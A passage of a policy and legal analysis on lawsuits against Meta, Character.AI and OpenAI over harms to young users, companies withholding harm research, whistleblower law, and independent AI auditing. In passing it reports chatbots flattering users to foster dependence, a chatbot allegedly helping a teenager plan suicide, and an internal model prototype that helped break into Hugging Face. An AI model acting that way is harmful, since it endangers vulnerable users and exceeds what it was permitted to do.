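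In the much larger Oakland case, four states, the first of a group of 29, were suing Meta on consumer protection and children's privacy grounds. They argued that Meta told users its apps were safe when its leaders knew otherwise. The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports that the states' exhibits included a 2016 email describing Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent".

On August 26, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed payments at $12 billion. About $5 billion more depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, but it agreed to limit teenagers' daily use, restrict their access at night and let an independent auditor examine its data and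 internal documents. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents these limits as a new industry standard and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them.

This settlement is probably the clearest case of a technology company's internal evidence contributing to enforceable duties nationwide. It came nearly three years after the states' first complaint and ten after the oldest email. The documents' effect is hard to separate from that of the two verdicts, the thousands of other claims and the legislation then pending in California. The settlement also leaves out some of the designs at issue, including infinite scroll, and does not resolve the suits by individuals and school districts.

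### Suits over suicide and self-harm

The best-known case against Character.AI concerned Sewell Setzer III, the Florida teenager whose death helped prompt California's first chatbot law. His mother sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology. Her complaint alleged that Google had judged that technology too dangerous to release. If true, this would have been strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, even though the finding came from Google rather than Character.AI.

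Character.AI argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and let most of the case proceed, including claims about the app's design. Character.AI and Google later settled on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what either company had known. Harrison Dupré notes that Character.AI and OpenAI both introduced parental controls after families sued. A lawsuit can therefore change a product without a judgment, but the change is not binding.

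By March 2026, OpenAI was fighting more than a dozen lawsuits over deaths and other harm. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old for whom California named its 2026 chatbot law, allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If the allegation is correct, the flags show that OpenAI's software had detected danger in Adam's messages, whereas a study can show that the company knew some users were in danger. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has argued that Adam misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

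On October 14, 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, adding to a dozen earlier ones. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that California's courts are handling many of the earlier cases together. Also on October 14, eight states sued OpenAI separately, in complaints that share large identical passages. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and could reach different answers.

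The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They point to warnings from whistleblowers and treat the chatbot's flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. They also cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI made those admissions voluntarily in July, about three months before they became part of a state's case.

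OpenAI's published research on emotional harm could be used in the same way, but a finding can prove that a company knew of a danger only from the time the company had it. The GPT-4o system card, which described testers who seemed attached to the model, appeared in August 2024, eight months before Adam Raine died. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal planning among its users appeared in October 2025, six months after his death. His parents' lawyers would want to know when OpenAI first had those figures, which they could learn only through discovery.

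Published research might be used in a different kind of case. The insurer Nippon Life is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by, among other things, telling a woman that her lawyer's advice was wrong. OpenAI has published research on why language models state false things confidently, and according to a Stanford Law School article, that research made the failure foreseeable.

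That argument is weaker than it seems, because a company can know that its model makes mistakes without knowing that it will lead a particular kind of user into a particular kind of harm. A court may want evidence that is closer to the injury. OpenAI could also present its publications as a warning, but few teenagers read system cards, so the warning would not reach most of the teenagers at risk.

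### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school, and then herself. Seven families of victims sued OpenAI in federal court in California. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that 30 more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, sued in September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

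The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was dangerous and failed to warn the police. OpenAI has said that it banned her account in June 2025 after detecting signs of violent activity. It considered contacting the police but decided that the case did not meet its threshold. The central evidence is therefore likely to be records of what the staff saw, who decided against a report, and what the company's rules required, rather than any published research.

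The plaintiffs must also show that OpenAI had a duty to act. American law does not usually require people to protect others from a third party. Since 1976, California has made an exception for psychotherapists whose patient poses a serious danger to an identifiable victim. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge the danger, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and relies mostly on software to detect the dangerous ones. If that software wrongly flagged one user in 100,000, a company with 900 million users would have to report 9,000 innocent people. But the plaintiffs have a good answer, because OpenAI's staff had already singled out this user and discussed what to do.

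The court may never reach these questions. In September OpenAI asked it to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). If OpenAI succeeds, the plaintiffs would have to start again under Canadian procedure. They could still seek documents there, but Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering, so OpenAI would probably pay less.

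British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the 30 new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, which he called inexcusable. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province intends to join the litigation if doing so would not interfere with the families' access to justice.

### Why causation is hard to prove

In Los Angeles, Meta pointed to an abusive home environment as another explanation for Kaley's problems (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026). Before the second Los Angeles trial, Meta told ABC News that the plaintiff had used TikTok far more than Instagram or Facebook (*Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles*, 2026).

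A study of many users can help a plaintiff prove causation, depending on how large an effect it finds. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 users become seriously dependent on an ordinary chatbot, and 15 in every 1,000 on a warmer version. The warmth accounts for 5 of those 15 cases, so the chance that it caused any one of them is only one in three. A civil plaintiff usually has to show that causation is more likely than not, so this study would not be enough by itself.

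If the warmer version instead produced 25 cases per 1,000, it would account for 15 of the 25, or 60%. American courts have sometimes looked for such a doubling of risk in cases about drugs and chemicals. The calculation is valid only if the study is sound and the plaintiff resembles its participants. Other evidence can make up for a weaker statistical effect, and a jury may find a transcript of a chatbot helping a teenager plan a suicide more persuasive than any percentage.

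Slow and common harms are the hardest to sue over. An adult who has gradually lost touch with friends may have no diagnosis, no obvious date of injury and losses too small for a lawyer to take the case. Someone whose employer replaced them with AI has even less basis for suing the developer, because the product worked as intended.

### Settlements and bankruptcy

Settlements are often good for plaintiffs, who get paid sooner and avoid the risk of losing, but they make it harder for others to find out what the company knew. Documents that lawyers show in open court usually become public, while those that the two sides only exchange during discovery often remain confidential. In the second Los Angeles case, Meta's settlement left Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap then settled before a jury had heard any evidence (Law360,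 *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

A settlement with a government can do more, because officials can insist on changes to the product. But even Meta's agreement with the states seems to require the states to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public would be unlikely to see the actual data. The next injured user may therefore have to obtain the same information again.

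A plaintiff who wins may also go unpaid. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company. People with injury claims usually have to wait until lenders with a claim on specific assets are paid, then share what is left with other creditors.

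Character.AI may not have much money left to pay claims. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, December 2026) gives the winning bid for the company's platform as just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Five awards the size of Kaley's would use up $30 million of that, even if no other creditor took anything. Insurance might cover some claims. Families who have also sued Google can still pursue a defendant with plenty of money, unlike those who sued only Character.AI.

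The bankruptcy also affects the evidence, because users' conversations are valuable to a buyer and are among the records a family would need to prove its case. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) describes the states' objections. Character.AI has since said that user data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18. The exception protects children's privacy, but families suing over a child's death will need someone to preserve those conversations.

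## Do companies withhold findings, and who protects staff who disclose them?

After the March 2026 verdicts against Meta, lawyers at other technology companies could reasonably consider advising against any research into harm. Such research creates evidence against the company, which could otherwise say it didn't know. If a company does the research but withholds the findings, outsiders may learn of them only from an employee who risks their job to disclose them.

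### Why it can pay not to look

Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in four chance that its chatbot's warm manner seriously harms some users (all numbers here are invented). A $2 million study would show whether it does. If the harm is serious, users will sue, and losing would cost the developer $400 million. The users have a 20% chance of winning if the developer never did the study, and 70% if it did the study and changed nothing. Making the chatbot less warm would cut their chance of winning to 5% but cost the developer $100 million in lost revenue.

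| Choice | Cost if the harm is serious | Expected cost, including any study |
|---|---|---|
| Do no study | $80 million | $20 million |
| Study, and change the chatbot if it is harmful | $120 million | $32 million |
| Study, and change nothing | $280 million | $72 million |

The developer saves $12 million by not doing the study. But the study is well worth doing if $400 million is a fair measure of the harm and changing the chatbot would prevent nearly all of it. It would then prevent almost $100 million of expected harm at an expected cost of $27 million, which includes the study and a one in four chance of having to change the chatbot. The developer ignores most of this benefit because it will probably never pay for the harm.

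A legal duty to investigate would change the developer's choice if the expected penalty for skipping the study were more than $12 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would be far too small, even if the state caught every offender. If the state caught one in four, the penalty would have to exceed $48 million. SB 1119's maximum of $5,000 per child for a negligent violation would reach $48 million with 9,600 children.

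A document shown at Meta's trial in Oakland suggests that companies weigh penalties when deciding whether to comply. According to MLex (2026), it included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." The Instagram executive listed as its lead author testified that he could not remember writing it.

Courts could also penalise wilful ignorance by treating a developer that deliberately avoided studying a harm as if it had known about it. In the example, the users' chance of winning against a developer that did no study would only have to rise from 20% to just over 32% for the study to become the cheaper choice. But it is difficult to prove that a developer avoided the question on purpose, since companies leave many things unstudied for ordinary reasons.

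Protecting developers that report in good faith has a limited effect. If a law barred suits against a developer that found the harm, reported it and changed the chatbot, the expected cost of studying would fall from $32 million to $27 million. That is still more than the $20 million expected cost of not studying, because most of the cost of studying comes from changing the product. The protection would make a duty to investigate easier to enforce, since the expected penalty would then have to exceed only $7 million.

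A broader protection could backfire. If the law kept the study out of court even when the developer reported to the regulator but left the chatbot unchanged, doing only that would cost the developer $22 million, which is less than fixing the problem.

The example leaves out some good reasons to do research. A study might improve the product, help recruit scientists or show that the chatbot is harmless. This developer has a three in four chance of a reassuring result, so if such a result were worth more than $16 million to it, it would do the study without any legal pressure.

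### What happened to research at Meta

One of Meta's largest internal studies documented widespread harmful experiences among young Instagram users. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told a Tennessee jury in July 2026 that the company had restricted the key findings even internally and never disclosed them to parents or the public (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Béjar is a critic of Meta and now a fellow at a research centre whose evidence featured in litigation against the company (NYU Center for Cybersecurity, 2026, *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling*). But as a former employee, he could also describe how Meta handled research.

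A Meta data analyst took the opposing view, telling the Tennessee jury that user research should stay internal because people misrepresent it when it leaks (Law360, *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). That is a fair concern about rough surveys that staff never meant to publish, but a weaker reason for restricting employees' access to a major study, since they can ask the researchers what the numbers mean.

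The Oakland trial produced more direct evidence of lawyers editing research. In July 2023 Instagram's well-being team was preparing slides for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. MLex reports that lawyers removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, suicide and self-harm, hate, and nudity at 1.5 times the adult rate, and content about eating disorders at 2.5 times the adult rate. The lawyers also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media to say that they "care deeply" about it.

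In an internal chat, one member of the team guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. Another thought the aim was "to avoid more facebook files", a reference to the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 articles based on documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee.

Mosseri testified that he had not known about the chat and had never encouraged staff to give him less information. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, said that figures cut from the beginning of the slides appeared later in them, and that the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts, protections that Meta introduced in 2024. If he is right, the editing did not stop executives from acting. But Fogu had written in the chat that the lawyers' changes "could change the outcome of the discussions".

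Other documents, unsealed in October 2026, concern research that lawyers tried to stop or change before it produced any findings. Cailin O'Connor, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, quotes them in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (2026). Researchers who wanted to work with the University of Chicago to follow young users' mental health over time complained that "Legal is trying to block or redesign" the study. They asked whether the lawyers would approve it if it asked only about positive outcomes. They understood that the lawyers would not approve any long-term study.

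O'Connor calls this design bias, because a study that measures only benefits cannot detect harm. Design bias can do more lasting damage than hiding a result, since no court can order a company to hand over a finding that never existed. However, the quoted messages give only the researchers' side, and research on children does raise legal problems, such as consent and privacy.

According to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*, the same documents describe a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to poor mental health. The documents do not show that Haidt's academic critics were working for Meta. *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt* (Heer, 2026) quotes two academics who deny that Meta ever approached them about it.

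O'Connor suspects staff wrote so openly because they had copied in lawyers and thought the messages would stay confidential. Other companies may have similar discussions but leave less evidence.

### Reports from AI developers

The evidence about AI developers is thinner and comes mostly from former employees and anonymous sources. The best-known dispute dates from 2020, when Google objected to a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental costs. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the paper and co-led Google's Ethical AI team, says Google fired her. Google said that she had resigned and that the paper overlooked relevant research. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Google then fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, after she protested. Google said she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

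In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish their work. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. DeepMind also placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind told the newspaper that its researchers could still publish and contribute to the wider field.

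Much of the withholding seems to be ordinary commercial secrecy, since companies don't want to help competitors build better models. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company also held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others. A review process that can block such comparisons could also block studies of users that reflect badly on the company.

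Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its safety pledges by delaying the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A late report can still inform a regulator, but people will have used the model in the meantime without knowing what the tests found.

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises a *WIRED* report in which anonymous insiders and experts said that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job displacement. They said it preferred positive findings, such as an estimate that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, said when he left in 2024 that it had become hard to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him.

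*WIRED* also reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. That is reasonable, but a government designing unemployment insurance needs to know the size of the problem even if OpenAI has no solution.

OpenAI's exit terms also once gave former staff a strong reason to stay silent. William Saunders, who resigned from its safety research team in February 2024, told the US Senate that departing employees could lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and that they had to keep the agreement itself secret. OpenAI dropped these terms in 2024 after journalists exposed them, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

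None of these accounts identifies a finished study of dependence or self-harm that an AI developer has hidden. This is only mildly reassuring, because the clearest examples from Meta came out at trial, and no comparable lawsuit against an AI developer has reached a jury yet.

### Will the Meta verdicts make AI companies study less?

Days after the March verdicts against Meta, Vanian (2026) wrote in *Meta’s court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that AI companies must now ask whether to keep funding research on users or suppress it. Meta had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier, partly to show that it took risks seriously, and their work became evidence against it. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that internal researchers once had relative freedom but no longer seemed to (Tech Defused, *Meta loses two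 jury trials over failure to police platform harms*).

The 2023 chat is good evidence that fear of lawsuits can change what researchers tell executives, but it can't show the effect of the verdicts, which came almost three years later. According to Vanian, Meta tightened its control of research after Haugen's leak in 2021. The complaints about DeepMind and OpenAI also came before the verdicts, and the sources gave mainly commercial or reputational reasons.

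At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has kept publishing. It released its study of wellbeing among Claude users in December 2026, more than eight months after the verdicts. But one published study doesn't show how many others lawyers advised against. Researchers cited in Eberly's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warn that AI companies may focus on technical questions about their models and give less attention to how the models affect people. That focus would suit a company worried about lawsuits, but it could equally reflect its scientists' expertise.

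Others reply that the juries punished concealment, not research. According to Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google*, New Mexico had to show that Meta's statements misled the public about a broader pattern of harm, but not that Meta's design had harmed any one child. That claim would have been much weaker if Meta had published the same research and described its products accurately.

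This reply is weaker in the Los Angeles case, where the jury found negligence as well as a failure to warn. Publishing a study may satisfy a duty to warn, but it does not make a dangerous design safe, so a company that published all its findings without changing the design could still lose.

Avoiding research also helps a developer less when outsiders can do it. Stanford Law School cites the Stanford study of chatbots' flattery and argues that a developer cannot easily call a documented failure unpredictable. In the invented example, outside research would raise the users' 20% chance of winning against a developer that had not done its own. Outside research is a weaker substitute when the harm is slow, like dependence, because developers hold most of the long-term records.

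Amy Mushahwar, the lawyer who advises companies to keep safety metrics, expects the verdicts to have the opposite effect. She told Bloomberg Government that companies would reassess safety and make sure "they understand the platform". Both predictions could be right, because a company might measure its safety features more carefully while avoiding open-ended studies of how its product affects people.

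### Whom does SB 53 protect?

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, they can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

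To be protected, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" what they report. If the employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to, for example, their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except anyone accused in the report.

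Other employees have narrower protection. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who tells a government agency or a suitable manager about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes, this includes breaches of SB 53. An engineer with no safety role could therefore rely on the general law to report that the company had skipped a test its framework promised, but could not rely on SB 53 to report a catastrophic danger that broke no rule.

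Critics say this gives a misleading impression of broad protection. The San Francisco Public Press traces the main restrictions to amendments in early September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The final version excludes contractors and board members, whom earlier drafts covered. Yet AI companies often use contractors to test models for weaknesses by attacking them, and they may be the first to find a danger.

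The threshold for catastrophic risk also excludes some very serious harm. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the wording suggests neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would qualify. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know that a danger was large enough.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a catastrophic danger before harm occurs, and the employee needs only reasonable cause for the prediction, not proof. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates the problem when it describes the law as mostly protecting reports made after harm has occurred. The criticism of the threshold is harder to answer. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law and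 expects companies to dispute its meaning in court, which an unemployed researcher may not be able to afford.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying the aim was to protect the public while taking seriously companies' concerns about trade secrets and unfair accusations. Those concerns explain limiting disclosures to the press better than they explain excluding contractors, since a confidential report to the Attorney General is unlikely to give a competitor anything.

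The sanctions for retaliation are weak. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for breaching whistleblower protections, a hundredth of the maximum for other violations of SB 53. An employee's lawsuit is a greater deterrent, because a court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay legal fees. Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or damages, though she notes that California employees may also be able to sue under the common law if their firing violates public policy.

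An employee may not know whether SB 53 covers their employer, because that depends on how much computing power the company has used to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two companies publicly confirmed to be covered, OpenAI and xAI.

### Wider protection in Europe

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, protects a much larger group. Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive lists employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, among others. The directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe a breach occurred, and the employer has to show that any later punishment was unrelated to the report.

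A whistleblower can report inside the company, to a public authority, or both. They can also go to the press if nobody responds properly within three months, or immediately if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. EU countries have implemented the rule on going to the press differently, so an employee would need local legal advice before contacting a journalist.

The AI Office has its own channel for whistleblowers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone professionally connected to a developer of general-purpose models can submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An employee could tell officials that a particular study exists, and the Commission could then use its powers to formally request it.

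The channel's main limitation is geographical. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support organisation, says on its page about the channel that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract governed by EU law. Most leading developers are American, and a researcher in San Francisco who used the channel would have to rely on anonymity.

It is also unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model. The EU has delayed many of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employee who finds discrimination in hiring software before then may need to report a breach of another law, such as one on data protection.

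### The proposed US federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties.

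LegisLetter's *S. 1792* explains that the bill would let workers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay. It would also stop employers from forcing such disputes into private arbitration, which Luskin says SB 53 allows. As of June 2026, the bill was still in the Senate committee that received it on the day it was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have urged the committee's chairman to support the bill, partly because AI companies have allegedly used restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements.

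### Can an employee safely report a social harm?

An employee who finds that a chatbot is making people dependent usually has to connect the harm to a breach of the law. The answers below assume that the employee reports to a public authority and has a contract under local law. No court has settled these questions.

| What the employee reports | Protection in California | Protection in the EU |
|---|---|---|
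| A study finds widespread dependence among adults, and the developer does nothing | Probably not, unless this breaks a law | Arguably, if the developer has failed to mitigate a systemic risk |
| The developer advertises the chatbot as safe although its research shows otherwise | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes the claim breaks consumer law | Probably, under consumer protection rules |
| From July 2027, the developer skips SB 1119's assessment of risks to children | Yes | Only if this also breaches EU law |
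| The developer's research shows that customers are replacing staff with its model | Probably not | Probably not |

In California, a researcher with an important finding about dependence may have less protection than a colleague who reports a misleading advertisement. SB 53's special protection does not apply, because the statute does not count dependence as a catastrophic risk. The general whistleblower law helps only if the researcher can point to a rule that the company has probably broken. As legislatures impose duties on companies to address more social harms, employees will be able to report more of those harms safely.

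According to the Institute for Law & AI, New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if only one person is at risk. A study linking a chatbot to self-harm could well meet that test. Findings about loneliness would be harder to fit, and findings about job losses probably would not qualify. The proposed federal law uses similar wording and would raise the same questions.

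Haugen took another route in 2021 when she complained to the US securities regulator that Facebook had misled investors about its research findings. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the regulator, however small the harm. This route is most useful at companies that sell shares to the public, and it depends on a false or misleading statement. If a developer says nothing about dependence, rather than denying it, its employees have much less to report.

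Haugen also gave documents to a newspaper. SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who does that, even if the danger is imminent.

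## Who checks a developer's account of its own risks?

A whistleblower can reveal findings that a company has hidden, but a more common problem is that nobody else can check the findings it publishes. For example, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI decided what counted as a sign, ran its own detection system on conversations that only it held, and wrote the report. The estimate may be about right, but readers have to take it on trust.

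Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. To find out, an independent reviewer has to see more than the company publishes.

### Audits, evaluations and academic research

In a compliance audit, an outsider compares what a company did with what a law or policy requires. An auditor working under SB 1119, California's law on children and chatbots, might check whether the operator assessed the risks before release and turned off push notifications by default. These questions have fairly definite answers, but the audit covers only what the rule requires, so a company could pass and still sell a chatbot that makes people lonely.

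An independent evaluation tests the model itself. Specialists might give a chatbot a thousand prompts and count how often it flatters the user or claims to be sentient. They need access to the model, though not necessarily to the company's files. The results show how the chatbot behaves, but the specialists can only infer how that behaviour affects someone after six months of use.

Academics with access to usage data can study the effects on people more closely, because they can follow the same users over time. They can also choose questions that the company would rather avoid. But the company holds the data and can usually refuse to share it. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab's month-long trial of ChatGPT shows that cooperation is possible, although it made OpenAI a partner in research on its own product.

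Outsiders can sometimes find a problem without the developer's cooperation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites Twitter's photo-cropping tool. Users noticed in 2020 that it favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed this. Anyone could repeat that test with a few photographs, but the evidence of dependence is mostly in other people's private conversations.

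### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Miles Brundage, who found it hard to publish on some subjects at OpenAI, wrote the January 2026 proposal with more than 40 co-authors. They want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims and to judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and one works for Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. They may be more inclined than most to see a need for auditors, but the proposal is also franker than most about what auditors cannot yet do.

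Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and "emergent social phenomena", such as people becoming addicted to AI or AI facilitating self-harm. The last is not usually included. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing in June 2026, the risks he named were cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

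Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. An auditor who tested only the products on sale would have had no reason to look at the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face.

Since some audits deserve more confidence than others, the proposal grades them by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

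| Level | What auditors rely on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for the most capable AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word; risks across the whole company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Still fewer assumptions; at AAL-4, auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

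Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. It can include the model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company might show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its own premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them.

An AAL-1 audit of OpenAI's 0.15% figure might check that the published method was sensible and that the arithmetic followed from the figures OpenAI supplied. At AAL-2, the auditors would probably see the unpublished error rates and could ask staff why they had defined attachment as they did. The auditors could be confident only at the highest level that OpenAI had not left out a second analysis with a worse result.

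Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. They also want new reviews after a major release or a serious incident. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering after four days, so a yearly audit would almost certainly have missed it.

### SB 813: voluntary verification

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for competent auditors but does not entitle them to audit anyone. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the framework, has until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an independent verification organization and how it can lose that status. The agency must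 at least consider an applicant's technical expertise, its ability to assess risks, and its independence from the companies it assesses.

Each designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy, the report covers the organisation's methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. It does not have to include findings about any company, so an organisation that discovered a popular chatbot was making people dependent could leave this out.

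The legal reward for being verified shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. According to CalMatters, the 2025 version offered certified developers a *rebuttable presumption* that they had exercised reasonable care. In a lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, the court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have given a private certifier considerable influence over whether victims could win.

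Under the final version, such an audit is only relevant evidence, and the law does not promise a verified company any protection from liability. The wording refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", not to the audit's result. A developer could therefore tell a jury that it had hired an auditor, but the plaintiff's lawyers would then certainly want to read the report.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that even this modest provision could make audits compulsory in practice. If courts treat an audit as a sign of care, a company without one may look careless. The group asked the legislature to specify that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish fault. The enacted law provides only that failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability, so some pressure to get audited remains, and that pressure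 is probably the law's best chance of changing what developers do.

### AB 1405: a registry of auditors

AB 1405 regulates auditors rather than developers. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California must be registered with the Government Operations Agency. The term covers only audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An academic experiment on loneliness would not count, so researchers could run one without registering.

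To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications, and a description of its procedures. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The agency does not examine auditors, so registration is closer to a directory listing than to a licence, although registered auditors must follow rules of conduct.

Those rules, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), address the more obvious conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess their own work or have a financial interest expected to impair their judgment, apart from reasonable pay for the audit. They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version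 that barred auditors from working for a client for a year after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period.

An audit report must describe any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and list gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. Without this last requirement, a company could get a clean report by withholding unfavorable files. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so a plaintiff could at least request them later in discovery.

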